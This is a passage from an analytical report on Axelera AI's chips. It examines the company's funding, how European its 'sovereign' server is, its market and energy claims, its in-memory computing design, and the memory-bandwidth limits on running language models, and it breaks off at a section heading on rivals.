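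The report does not name the IPCEI, but the most likely candidate is a new one on advanced semiconductor technologies. In December 2025, Holland High Tech's *IPCEI AST interest survey* (2025) invited Dutch companies to express interest. The programme covers research, development and first use in production, so it could help pay for a new chip but not for routine manufacturing. RVO's *IPCEI on Advanced Semiconductor Technologies* (2025) includes AI accelerators among the programme's fields. In that field, the programme aims to develop other kinds of chip, for the edge and elsewhere, rather than compete with standard GPUs on the most advanced processes. Axelera's design, which computes inside memory, fits that description well.

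Applicants must estimate their "funding gap", as Business Finland's *IPCEI Application Template* shows. This is roughly a project's costs minus its expected income, both in today's money. If a chip would cost €500 million to develop and bring in €350 million, the gap is €150 million, which is normally the most the state may pay.

Axelera would therefore have to persuade officials that a project needs hundreds of millions in public money to be worth doing, while persuading investors that the company will grow enormously. Both claims can be true, because a company may earn its profits from other products, or from later versions of a chip that lost money at first. But investors would learn a lot from seeing the forecast Axelera gives the government.

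### How much of a "sovereign" server is European

On 3 December 2026 Axelera and the French processor designer SiPearl announced what they call Europe's first sovereign server dedicated to AI. It contains one SiPearl processor, Rhea1, and four of Axelera's Europa chips. Rhea1 runs the operating system and sends data to the Europa chips, which run the AI models. The companies promised the first deliveries within days and wider sales from 2027, but gave no price. GeekRadar's *SiPearl and Axelera pair European chip designs in an AI inference server* (2026) noted that the complete system's performance was still unknown.

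"Sovereign" has no agreed technical meaning. Companies and governments use it to mean free from foreign control, which a server can be in some respects but not in others.

Both companies have their headquarters in the EU and are subject to European law. But Axelera's backers include BlackRock and Samsung's venture fund, and the company has not published its ownership breakdown, so outsiders cannot check whether Europeans hold a majority. Del Maffeo wants to list the company on a North American stock exchange, which would open its ownership further.

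The server's strongest claim to being European is its design. Axelera designed Europa's AI cores itself, and both companies plan future products and support customers from Europe, according to Peddie. SiPearl's *Rhea1 brought to life, one giant leap for EU sovereignty* (2026) calls Rhea1 the most complex server processor ever designed in Europe. But its 80 processor cores and the network that connects them are ready-made designs from Arm. Arm is based in Britain, which is in Europe but not in the EU, and SoftBank of Japan owns most of the company.

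Rhea1 also uses Arm's instruction set, so the server depends on the kind of licence that DARE was set up to avoid. Europa has 16 RISC-V cores, which prepare data for its AI cores and process the results. An open instruction set frees a designer from one foreign licensor, but American and Chinese companies can use it on the same terms. It also does not prevent a European designer from selling part of its business abroad, as Codasip did.

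DARE also depends on licensed circuit designs, even with RISC-V. The partners negotiated a joint purchase from outside suppliers of the designs that connect the chiplets to memory and other devices, which CORDIS calls "indispensable". The memory chips come almost entirely from South Korean and American companies. Rhea1 carries four stacks of memory in its package, and each Europa chip uses up to 64 gigabytes more, so the server could not run without their chips.

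The claim is weakest on manufacturing. TSMC makes Rhea1 in Taiwan on a 6-nanometre process, and Axelera also depends on Asian foundries. The EU's phrase "fully homegrown" can therefore apply only to the design, and even the design includes licensed parts. Chips made in Asia do not end reliance on foreign chips as most readers would understand it.

The customer decides where the data goes, whichever company made the chips. A hospital can keep patient records in its own building on a server with Axelera's chips or one with Nvidia GPUs. Much of the talk of "data sovereignty" is therefore an argument for edge computing, which helps Axelera only if its chips do that job better or more cheaply than others.

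European design matters more after the sale. A server needs security fixes and software updates for years, and the supplier decides how long to provide them. If a foreign government ordered its companies to stop serving certain customers, a European supplier would be freer to keep serving them, and European officials would have more influence over that supplier. Buyers can also press a company in Eindhoven to support the models they need, although large customers of an American supplier can do the same. This is the best argument for the server, and it is stronger for a defence ministry than for a shop that uses a camera to count visitors.

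Critics can answer that control over the design is worth little if nobody in Europe can make the chip. A blockade of Taiwan or a ban on exports could cut off new supplies, and moving a design to another foundry usually takes years because engineers have to adapt it to a different process. But TSMC also makes most of Nvidia's GPUs, so a European buyer that chose Nvidia instead would still face much of this risk. Servers already delivered would keep running whichever chips they used, and buyers of the European chips could still contact the engineers able to repair the software.

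Buyers who want this control may have to accept older technology. Rhea1 first ran in May 2026, five years late, as van Gerven reported in *Europe’s first homegrown server CPU powers on after five-year delay* (2026). It uses cores that Arm introduced in 2020. Axelera did not cause the delay, and its Europa chips do most of the AI work, but a slow host processor can leave accelerators idle for lack of data.

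Public bodies are among the buyers most likely to accept that trade. In April 2026 SiPearl announced in its *Press corner* that its processors and Axelera's accelerators would power the European inference section of IT4LIA, a supercomputer in Italy. EuroHPC helps fund both IT4LIA and Titania. Such an order brings in revenue and gives engineers a large system to learn from, but it does not show that a private company with a free choice would buy the same chips.

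## Market and energy forecasts behind the investment

Orders from public supercomputers are unlikely to repay more than $450 million, so Axelera's private backers need a large commercial market. In its February release, the company forecast an inference market of more than $250 billion by 2030. It said that inference costs 15 times as much as training over a model's life, and that its use is growing 31-fold a year. It also said that edge AI chip companies attracted over $60 billion of venture funding in three years. Del Maffeo argued that data centres are also reaching the limits of their power and cooling.

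### The $250 billion market

The first number comes from *AI Inference Market*, a forecast by MarketsandMarkets, which sells market research. The firm expects the market to grow from $106 billion in 2025 to $255 billion in 2030, or 19.2% a year. It published the forecast in February 2025 (*AI Inference Market Size, Share & Trends*, 2025), a year before Axelera quoted it.

The total covers processors, memory and networking equipment. MarketsandMarkets started with shipments of AI servers, assumed how many parts of each kind were used for inference, and multiplied by average prices. As a check, it assigned a percentage of each supplier's revenue to inference and added up the results. Its public page gives neither set of assumptions, so an outsider cannot reproduce the total. About 70% of its interviewees were on the supply side. Suppliers know their own sales but benefit from optimistic forecasts.

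The forecast Axelera picked does not look inflated next to others, though the forecasters may not all count the same things. S&P Global (2026) starts from a similar figure, $101 billion in 2025, but expects $532 billion by 2030 because it expects companies to run AI agents continuously. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026) quotes a third forecast of $349 billion by 2032, which works out to about $246 billion in 2030 at a constant growth rate.

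### How much of the market is at the edge

The larger problem is that most of this market is for products Axelera doesn't sell. MarketsandMarkets divides the total into cloud, on-premises and edge, but gives the dollar amounts only in its paid report. The public page shows only which segments are largest: GPUs among processors, the cloud among places of use, and cloud companies among customers. Two of the five companies MarketsandMarkets calls leading suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are major memory makers. The report profiles 28 companies, including the edge-chip makers Hailo and SiMa, but not Axelera.

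*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the research firm IDTechEx, gives a forecast for all AI chips. IDTechEx also has a separate forecast for edge chips, which Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Chips for Edge Applications 2024-2034* summarises.

| Forecaster | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MarketsandMarkets | Processors, memory and networking for inference | $255 billion in 2030 |
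| S&P Global | Infrastructure revenue from inference | $532 billion in 2030 |
| IDTechEx | All AI chips, including chips rented through the cloud | Just under $300 billion in 2034 |
| IDTechEx | Edge AI chips | More than $22 billion in 2034 |

In IDTechEx's figures, edge chips make up about 7% of the total, but that total includes training chips, which Axelera's figure excludes. If half the spending on other chips went to training, edge chips would be about 14% of the inference market. Applying 7% and 14% to MarketsandMarkets' total gives an edge market of very roughly $19 billion to $35 billion.

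Even the lower end may be too high, because IDTechEx's forecasts are out of date. According to TechInsights' *When Will the Edge AI Chip Market Bloom?*, sales of data-centre AI chips had already reached $138 billion in 2024, up from $1.6 billion in 2018. The edge market was larger until 2022, but then stagnated.

Axelera also cannot compete for all of the edge market. IDTechEx expects consumer electronics to be the market's largest segment, and TechInsights attributes the market's early lead to smartphones. Phone makers generally use a main processor with a built-in AI accelerator, so they do not need a separate chip like Metis.

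On-premises servers are a better prospect, since Axelera designed Europa partly for them. Deloitte expects most inference in 2026 to stay in large data centres, worth $400 billion or more, and companies to spend about $50 billion on on-premises systems. MarketsandMarkets expects on-premises use to grow fastest. But Nvidia also sells to these customers, and Europa is still new.

A 1% market share would bring Axelera $2.55 billion a year if the market is worth $255 billion, but $220 million if it is worth $22 billion. Sales of $220 million would still be a success for a company of about 200 people, so the case for investing doesn't depend on the larger market estimate. But an investor who uses that estimate to value Axelera could overestimate its revenue more than tenfold for the same market share.

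### Fifteen times the cost of training

Axelera cites an article called "Training vs. Inference: The $300B AI Shift Everyone is Missing" for both the 15-fold and the 31-fold claims. The footnote gives no author, publisher or date. The release describes no method, so readers cannot tell which models the figures cover or which costs they include.

The best-documented spending suggests a much lower ratio of inference to training costs. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research group. Inference therefore cost 60% as much as training. These figures cover one year of spending across the whole company, including training for models not yet released, so they do not show the lifetime cost of any one model.

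The ratio can be far higher if the training cost covers less. For example, OpenAI's $1.8 billion would be 15 times the cost of a single $120 million training run. *AI Inference vs Training Infrastructure*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives a range of 15 to 118 times, reportedly based on OpenAI's 2024 numbers. The release's figure may have a similar origin, but its footnote isn't enough to confirm that.

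There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that inference typically costs 15 times as much as training for large language models. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, which raises the cost of training but makes each answer cheaper. If inference did cost 15 times as much, the developer could usually save money by shifting some spending to training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* therefore concludes that AI companies should spend comparable amounts on the two, provided they can freely trade one for the other.

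Epoch AI checked this against OpenAI's output, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI was then generating about 36 trillion tokens a year. A typical model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each took about three times as much compute to process as a token during inference, when the trained model is in use. Training therefore took as much compute as about 30 trillion tokens of inference, close to one year's output. At that rate, inference would take more than 12 years to use 15 times as much compute as training.

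For the small vision models that run on Metis, though, a ratio of 15 may be much too low. If an engineer trains a model for one day on a 230-watt GPU, the training uses about 5.5 kilowatt-hours. If 1,000 cameras then run the model non-stop for a year on 10-watt chips, they use about 88,000 kilowatt-hours, or 16,000 times as much. Axelera is right that inference can use far more energy than training, but the ratio depends so heavily on the model and the number of devices that a single figure means little.

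### Use growing 31-fold a year

The release says "utilization" is growing 31-fold. In computing, utilisation usually means the share of a machine's capacity in use, which cannot exceed 100%, so Axelera presumably means the amount of use.

Contrary Research, citing OpenRouter, reports that use of language models rose 30-fold in a year. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many suppliers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that the company handled about 10 trillion tokens a year before its recent growth and now serves more than 5 million developers. A young service can grow that fast partly by winning customers from others, so OpenRouter's growth is a poor guide to the whole market.

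Worldwide, the capacity to run models is growing much more slowly: Epoch AI estimates that it more than triples each year. Use can outpace capacity for a while if chips were idle or people switch to smaller models. But two years of 31-fold annual growth would multiply use by 961, while capacity that tripled each year would grow only ninefold.

The claim also fits poorly with the $250 billion forecast, in which MarketsandMarkets expects revenue to grow 19.2% a year. If use grew 31-fold in the same year, hardware revenue per unit of use would have to fall by about 96%. Both could happen, but chip makers would then earn very little extra money from the growth in use.

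### $60 billion of venture funding

The last number comes from an article published by the industry association Edge AI and Vision Alliance (2024) and based on data from the website AltIndex. The funding figures come from the research firm Market.us, and the article doesn't explain how Market.us collected them.

Axelera's release changed the meaning of the $60 billion figure in two ways. The article counts funding for all AI chip start-ups, while the release applies the total to edge chips alone. The release also places the funding in "just the past three years", which in February 2026 would mean roughly 2023 to 2025. The article covers 2022 to 2024, with about $15 billion in 2022, just over $20 billion in 2023 and a forecast of more than $25 billion for 2024, which was still in progress. Over 40% of the $60 billion was therefore a forecast when the article appeared.

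Axelera used the figure to argue that the market is crowded and confusing for customers, and that a well-funded company will stand out. The true edge total would be smaller. That weakens the argument about crowding, but it also makes Axelera's $450 million look larger compared with its direct rivals' funding.

### Data-centre electricity and its limits

Del Maffeo's claim about power has better support. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projected that the total would reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three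 quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

Growth could be faster. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* projects that demand for data-centre power will rise from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 gigawatts in 2030, with inference growing 35% a year to make up more than 40% of the 2030 total. If data centres used the same fraction of the projected power in 2030 as the IEA's figure implies for 2025, they would consume about 1,300 terawatt-hours that year.

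The IEA says growth is limited by delays in connecting data centres to the grid and by shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. Edge chips avoid the grid delays because a shop can plug a 10-watt device into an existing socket. The memory shortage still affects them, since Metis products come with 4 or 16 gigabytes of memory and Europa can use more.

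Chips like Metis would also do little to reduce data centres' total electricity use. A million of them drawing 10 watts all year would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours. Even if data centres needed ten times as much energy for the same work, moving it to these chips would save about 0.8 terawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of the IEA's projection for 2030. The data centres now under construction are mostly for large models that Metis cannot run. Energy savings are therefore a stronger reason for an individual customer to buy Axelera's chips than for expecting the chips to solve the problem of data centres' electricity demand.

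### When the edge saves energy

Whether that customer saves energy depends on the whole system. Baltieri and Peruzzi list power ratings of 8 to 15 watts for Metis and 230 watts for the Nvidia workstation GPU they used as a reference. But one GPU can serve many cameras at once, so a fair comparison has to divide its power among them.

A security camera streaming video to a data centre at 4 megabits per second would send 43 gigabytes a day. Estimates of the energy needed to send a gigabyte vary widely, partly because network equipment draws almost the same power whether it is busy or quiet. The table uses 0.001 and 0.01 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. It assumes that a fully loaded 230-watt GPU can handle 100 cameras, and excludes cooling and the computers that host the chips.

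| Set-up | Processing per camera per day | Data transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10-watt edge chip per camera | 0.24 kWh | None | 0.24 kWh |
| One 10-watt edge chip for four cameras | 0.06 kWh | None | 0.06 kWh |
| Shared GPU, low network estimate | 0.06 kWh | 0.04 kWh | 0.10 kWh |
| Shared GPU, high network estimate | 0.06 kWh | 0.43 kWh | 0.49 kWh |

With one chip per camera, processing at the edge uses half as much energy as in the data centre on the high estimate of network energy, and more than twice as much on the low one. With four cameras per chip, the edge uses less energy on both estimates. Edge processing therefore compares best at a site with several cameras, a small model and constant work for the chip. Unlike video, a question to a chatbot is only a few kilobytes, so sending it takes almost no energy.

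Idle time makes edge devices less energy-efficient. Suppose a chip draws 10 watts when working and 3 watts when waiting, and works one hour a day. It uses 79 watt-hours a day, only 10 of them for useful work. A data centre can fill a GPU's quiet hours with other customers' work. An edge device can reduce the waste by switching the chip off until a motion sensor wakes it, but this doesn't suit some devices, such as a robot that must react instantly.

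Data centres can also save energy by batching, which means processing several requests together. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes in INT8, and the chip has to read nearly all of them to produce each token. If 32 people are using the model at once, a GPU can read the weights once and produce a token for each person, so reading them takes 1/32 of the energy per token. A robot with one user can't save energy this way because it has no other requests to batch. The saving matters most for language models, since moving weights from separate memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic.

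Some of the energy saving attributed to edge computing comes from using specialised chips. Baltieri and Peruzzi quote estimates that servers with specialised inference chips use 35% to 70% less power than GPU servers at similar or better speed. A data centre could install such chips and get the same saving, along with the benefits of sharing and batching. That would weaken the case for edge computing more than it would hurt Axelera, which could sell to data centres too.

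Finally, a model may not run on the device at all. One with 70 billion weights needs about 70 gigabytes in INT8, more than four times the memory of the larger Metis version. Small models can also fail if they use operations the chip doesn't support. Baltieri and Peruzzi found that four of their twelve vision models failed on the rival Hailo-8 chip, and that Metis had the same limits.

A developer can get around this by running a small model on the device and sending only the hard requests to a large one in a data centre. If the small model uses 1 unit of energy per request and the large one uses 10, this saves energy as long as the device handles more than one request in ten by itself. When it handles 70%, the average request takes 4 units instead of 10. When it handles only 5%, the average rises to 10.5, because nearly every request runs on both models.

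## How the chips work and what their designers report

An edge chip's energy use depends largely on where it stores a model's weights. Axelera's chips store as many as they can in on-chip memory, beside the circuits that multiply them. This suits small vision models but helps much less with language models, most of which are too big to fit.

### Why moving a number costs more than multiplying it

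A chip carries numbers as voltages on wires. It uses energy each time it charges a wire, and longer wires take more. The wires inside a multiplier are a tiny fraction of a millimetre long, while a number stored in a separate memory chip has to cross that chip, part of a circuit board and then the processor. The separate chip is usually DRAM, which holds each bit as charge in a capacitor and has to copy a whole row of cells into a buffer before it can read one number.

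Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that reading 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip. Since 64 bits hold eight INT8 weights, fetching each weight takes roughly 160 to 325 picojoules. These figures are for an older manufacturing process.

A chip can spread the energy of fetching a weight from memory over many operations by using the weight repeatedly. In *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025) calculate the energy of a task by multiplying the number of operations by the energy of each, then adding the bytes read from each memory multiplied by that memory's energy per byte. (Benini is the professor who introduced Axelera's founders to each other.) The paper's illustrative values are 0.5 picojoules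 per operation and 100 picojoules per byte from the most distant memory. An INT8 weight takes up one byte, and each use requires a multiplication and an addition, which together take 1 picojoule. Fetching the weight from the most distant memory therefore takes 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic if the chip uses it once, but only a tenth as much if the chip uses it 1,000 times.

### A layer as a matrix-vector multiplication

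A neural network consists of layers, and a typical layer turns one list of numbers into another. To get each output, it multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. Mathematicians call the list of inputs a vector and the grid of weights a matrix, so the whole step is a matrix-vector multiplication. Here is a matrix for a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

| | Weight for input 1 | Weight for input 2 |
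|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 4 |

If the inputs are 3 and 2, the first output is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 4, and the second is 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 11. The network then applies an activation function, a rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. For the inputs 1 and 5, the same weights give −3 and 21, and this rule changes −3 to 0.

Image networks reuse their weights heavily. In a convolution, the most common kind of layer in these networks, the chip applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture. If a layer covers 80 by 80 positions, the chip uses each weight 6,400 times per picture. Matrix-vector multiplications make up 70% to 90% of all operations in deep learning, according to Eleftheriou in *The Metis AI Platform A technical Deepdive*, so a chip designer gains most by making them more efficient.

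### Multiplying inside the memory

Axelera stores the weights in SRAM, a fast memory that holds each bit in a small loop of transistors. SRAM takes more space per bit than DRAM, but manufacturers can build it on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic circuits. Axelera places multipliers among the memory cells, a design called digital in-memory computing (D-IMC).

In the example, the chip writes the weights 2, −1, 1 and 4 into SRAM once. It sends the input 3 to the weights 2 and 1, and the input 2 to the weights −1 and 4. A circuit beside each weight multiplies it by the input, and adders add the products to get 4 and 11. For the next inputs, 1 and 5, the chip has to move only those two numbers because the weights are already in place.

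Each of Metis's four cores does this with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, or 262,144 weights at once, according to Verhoef's *How Axelera AI Uses Digital Compute-in-Memory* (2024). If every multiplication took one clock tick, each core would reach 419 TOPS, at two operations per weight and 0.8 billion ticks a second. Axelera states an eighth of that, 52.4 TOPS, so each multiplication presumably takes eight ticks, one for each bit of the input. The four cores together reach 209.6 TOPS. Axelera lists 214 TOPS in its brochures, which corresponds to a clock about 2% faster.

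Each core can store about a million weights beside its multipliers, divided into four sets. While it multiplies with one set, it can load the others in the background. Metis has about 52 megabytes of SRAM in total, including the cores' other working memory and a larger memory they share. That is enough to hold ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights, at INT8. Only about 4 million of those weights fit beside the multipliers at once, but fetching the rest from elsewhere on the chip still takes far less energy than fetching them from DRAM.

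Each output of a depth-wise convolution depends on only a few inputs, so most of the grid's 262,144 multipliers would be idle during such a layer. Axelera gave each core a separate unit for depth-wise convolutions and another for activation functions.

### The analog alternative

Most early in-memory chips were analog. An analog chip turns each input into a voltage or a pulse, and each memory cell produces a signal proportional to the input times the weight it stores. The signals add up on a shared wire, so the chip needs fewer adders. A converter then turns the total into a digital number.

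Electrical noise and small differences between cells alter the total. In the example, the wire might carry 4.2 instead of 4, and 3.9 the next time. A finer converter can reduce the rounding error but not the noise, and it needs much more energy. According to the formulas in *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024), adding up 512 products with 8-bit inputs requires a 12- to 13-bit converter, and a 12-bit conversion takes about 21 times as much energy as an 8-bit one.

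Designers of analog chips therefore often use shorter numbers and train the network to tolerate errors. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) describes an analog design with weights of 2 to 4 bits. With networks trained this way, the design's errors reduced accuracy by 0.1% on handwritten digits and 0.4% on two collections of small photographs. These losses are small, but a customer with a finished model may lack the data or staff to retrain it.

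In their comparison, Sun and colleagues found that digital designs generally did more calculation per square millimetre than analog ones, even though analog computing has a reputation for being denser because a wire takes less space than an adder. Analog designs with large arrays could use less energy on ordinary convolutions, while small digital arrays did better on depth-wise ones. Axelera probably gave up some peak energy efficiency by going digital, but not density.

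In return, it got exact arithmetic. The largest product of two INT8 numbers is 16,384, and Metis can add up to about 16,000 products for one output. The total can't exceed about 270 million, and Metis's 32-bit adders can hold 2.1 billion, so the chip never has to round a sum. The same input always gives the same output, which makes faults easier to reproduce.

The chip's results are exact only for the 8-bit numbers it receives, because quantization has already changed the model. In his 2024 conference slides, *Beyond the Edge*, Eleftheriou reports that ResNet-50 lost 0.16 percentage points of accuracy on Metis compared with the original model. YOLOv5m, which finds objects in pictures, lost 1.09 points from a score of about 45, or 2.4%. Axelera calls its accuracy losses negligible, which is fair for ResNet-50 but more debatable for YOLOv5m.

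### Where 15 TOPS per watt comes from

Axelera's best-known efficiency figure comes from a paper its own engineers presented at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in February 2024. *Metis AIPU* (Hager, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip made on a 12-nanometre process that reaches 209.6 TOPS, with an efficiency of 15 TOPS per watt. Axelera AI (2022) had reported 14.1 TOPS per watt for Thetis, its earlier and smaller test chip, so the company kept about the same efficiency when it moved to a full product.

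Eleftheriou reports that the engineers used random inputs and weights with no sparsity, meaning no added zeros. Zeros save energy because the circuits that handle them barely switch. With many zeros, the efficiency rose to 82 TOPS per watt, though the chip did less work per second. Axelera showed restraint by advertising 15 TOPS per watt instead of the higher number.

The slides label the 15 TOPS per watt "IMC efficiency", so the figure covers the in-memory multipliers and not the whole chip. At that rate, the multipliers alone would draw about 14 watts at the full speed of 214 TOPS. Botija's *Breaking the Edge Performance Ceiling* puts the average power of a Metis chip at 4 to 8 watts. A Metis running at its usual power therefore operates well below 214 TOPS.

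The same slides give the chip's speeds on real networks, which allow an estimate of its actual rate of work. The last two columns are based on assumed counts of about 8.2 billion operations per picture for ResNet-50 and 49 billion for YOLOv5m.

| Network | Pictures per second | Pictures per second per watt | Implied power | TOPS achieved | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,155 | 394 | 8 W | 26 | 3.2 |
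| YOLOv5m | 369 | 46 | 8 W | 18 | 2.3 |

On these networks, Metis reached about a tenth of its theoretical peak performance and roughly a fifth to a seventh of its headline efficiency. Other chips also fall short of their peaks. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) notes that most publications on in-memory chips report only peak figures for the memory block, which also makes newer records hard to compare with Metis. The VLSI Symposium (2026), another chip conference, highlighted a digital in-memory design from TSMC that reached up to 234.4 TOPS per watt on a 2-nanometre test chip. This suggests that Axelera's approach can benefit from newer manufacturing processes, but a finished product would not necessarily be 15 times as efficient as Metis.

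Pictures per second per watt is a more useful measure for a buyer. Verhoef showed one Metis chip running a smaller version of the same object detector, YOLOv5s, on 24 video streams at 15 frames a second each. A shop or factory can compare the number of streams with the number of cameras it has.

### Europa and the Server 250p

Europa has eight AI cores, twice as many as Metis, and a theoretical peak of 629 TOPS at INT8, three times that of Metis. The extra cores account for part of the increase, and a faster clock probably accounts for the rest. Eight grids of the size used in Metis would reach 629 TOPS at 1.2 billion clock ticks a second, compared with 0.8 billion for Metis.

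| | Metis | Europa |
|---|---|---|
| AI cores | 4 | 8 |
| Peak speed at INT8 | 209.6 to 214 TOPS | 629 TOPS |
| SRAM shared by the cores | 32 MB | 128 MB |
| External memory | Up to 16 GB | Up to 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Average power, according to Botija | 4 to 8 W | 20 to 45 W |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC, 12 nm | Samsung, 5 nm |

Europa has 16 RISC-V vector cores, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. These cores and a built-in video decoder handle jobs such as decoding a camera's video and resizing its frames. With Metis, the host computer does this work. The additions lower the chip's rated TOPS per watt but should save energy for the whole system, according to xpu.pub's *Axelera’s Europa NPU Hits 629 TOPS in 45 W*.

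Sources disagree about what the 45-watt figure means. Axelera AI's *Europa AIPU* calls it the thermal design power, the amount of heat that a cooling system should be able to remove. xpu.pub calls it the average power, and Botija puts it at the top of the average range. None of them gives the chip's power draw while it performs 629 trillion operations a second, so dividing that rate by 45 watts does not give a measured efficiency.

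Axelera sells Europa on a compact card, the Edge 232p, and on a larger one for servers, the Server 250p. Peddie reported that the Server 250p has four Europa chips, a theoretical peak of 2,516 TOPS and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, with a combined bandwidth of 800 gigabytes a second. The four chips' power budgets add up to 180 watts, excluding the rest of the card.

### What is known of Titania

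Titania is still a design. According to the announcement on the University of Bristol site, Axelera described it in 2025 as a set of chiplets that would combine D-IMC with RISC-V cores, with speed rising almost in proportion to the number of chiplets. In November 2026 Axelera AI (2026) said the architecture would match a data-centre server while costing less and using less power than a server with Nvidia's RTX 6000 graphics cards. It is supposed to fit into the air-cooled racks that companies and laboratories already own.

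Near-proportional growth is easier for calculation than for a whole program, because a program also requires chiplets to exchange data. Engineers can simulate that before manufacturing, but they need working chips to confirm speed and power.

### Why one user can't use 629 TOPS

A language model generates its tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the chip has to reread nearly the whole model each time.

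Axelera rates a single Europa for models of up to 32 billion weights. At INT4, each weight takes up half a byte, so a model of that size occupies 16 gigabytes. Europa reads at most 200 gigabytes a second and must read all the weights for each token, so it can generate no more than 12.5 tokens a second for one user (200 ÷ 16). At INT8, the limit falls to 6.25.

At 12.5 tokens a second, text appears faster than most people read, so a single person chatting with the model might be satisfied. But if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, that person would wait more than 13 minutes.

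More arithmetic circuits would not raise the limit. Europa can do 629 trillion operations and read 200 billion bytes a second, so it could do 3,145 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At INT8, serving one user takes only two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The chip would therefore do about 0.4 trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of its peak.

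D-IMC does not help much here either, because it saves energy by leaving the weights in place. Verhelst and colleagues note that in-memory designs lose much of their advantage if they have to load new weights constantly. At Metis's 15 TOPS per watt, the arithmetic for one token of a 32-billion-weight model would take about 0.004 joules. Reading the model's 16 gigabytes of weights at 100 picojoules per byte would take 1.6 joules, almost 400 times as much, so even a perfectly efficient multiplier would hardly change the total.

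When the chip reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at the start, so it can load a group of weights once and apply them to many tokens. The arithmetic for reading a 2,000-token prompt with the same 32-billion-weight model would take about 0.2 seconds at Europa's theoretical peak. Writing a 2,000-token answer at INT4 would take at least 160 seconds.

Two techniques can get around this limit. A small model can guess several tokens ahead, and the large model can check them in one pass. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Patel and Singh cite Mixtral 8×7B, which has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. At INT4 and 200 gigabytes a second, reading only those weights would raise the limit from about 8.6 tokens a second to 31, though the memory still has to hold all 46.7 billion.

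A single user may not get the full benefit of the Server 250p's 800 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes at INT4. If all four chips work on each layer together, each reading a quarter of the weights, the limit is about 23 tokens a second. If each chip holds a different group of layers, a token passes through the chips in turn, so only one chip at a time works for that user and the limit is 5.7 tokens a second. The other chips can serve other users in the meantime. Eleftheriou lists support for this second arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, among the goals for this generation.

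### Many users and the cost of their contexts

Batching several users' requests makes better use of the chip. With 32 users in a batch, Europa would do 64 operations per byte of weights instead of two. On this arithmetic alone, it would need almost 1,600 users to reach its peak computing speed.

But each user needs a separate key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results it will need again for later tokens. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the chip has to read all of it to write each new token.

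The size of the cache in bytes is 2 × the number of layers × the number of key-value heads × the numbers stored per head × the tokens so far × the bytes per number. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, that is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes per token in a 16-bit format. A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up 537 megabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens about 17 gigabytes. The model itself uses 8 gigabytes at INT8, so Europa's 64 gigabytes would have room for only three of the longer conversations.

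The table shows the highest speeds that 200 gigabytes a second would allow with this model, if every user had a context of 4,096 tokens.

| Users | Weights read per step | Caches read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 GB | 0.5 GB | 23 | 23 |
| 8 | 8 GB | 4.3 GB | 16 | 130 |
| 32 | 8 GB | 17.2 GB | 8 | 254 |
| 100 | 8 GB | 53.7 GB | 3 | 324 |

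Serving eight users instead of one raises the chip's total tokens per second more than fivefold. An increase from 32 users to 100 adds only about a quarter, and each user waits more than twice as long for every token. With 100 users, the chip spends most of its time reading caches and still does arithmetic at less than 1% of its theoretical peak rate.

In 2024, Eleftheriou expected the second-generation chip to produce more than 3,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 8B for a large group of users. At 200 gigabytes a second, the chip could read at most 67 megabytes per token, which is the cache for about 500 tokens of context. It could therefore reach the forecast speed for short questions and answers but not for long documents, unless the software shrinks the cache. Storing the cache in 8 bits would double the possible context length.

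Vision models mostly avoid the problem. YOLOv5m has about 21 million weights, which take up about 21 megabytes at INT8 and fit in Europa's 128 megabytes of shared SRAM. These memory figures support xpu.pub's expectation that customers would use Europa for computer vision at first, even though it can run language models.

### What Axelera claims against its rivals

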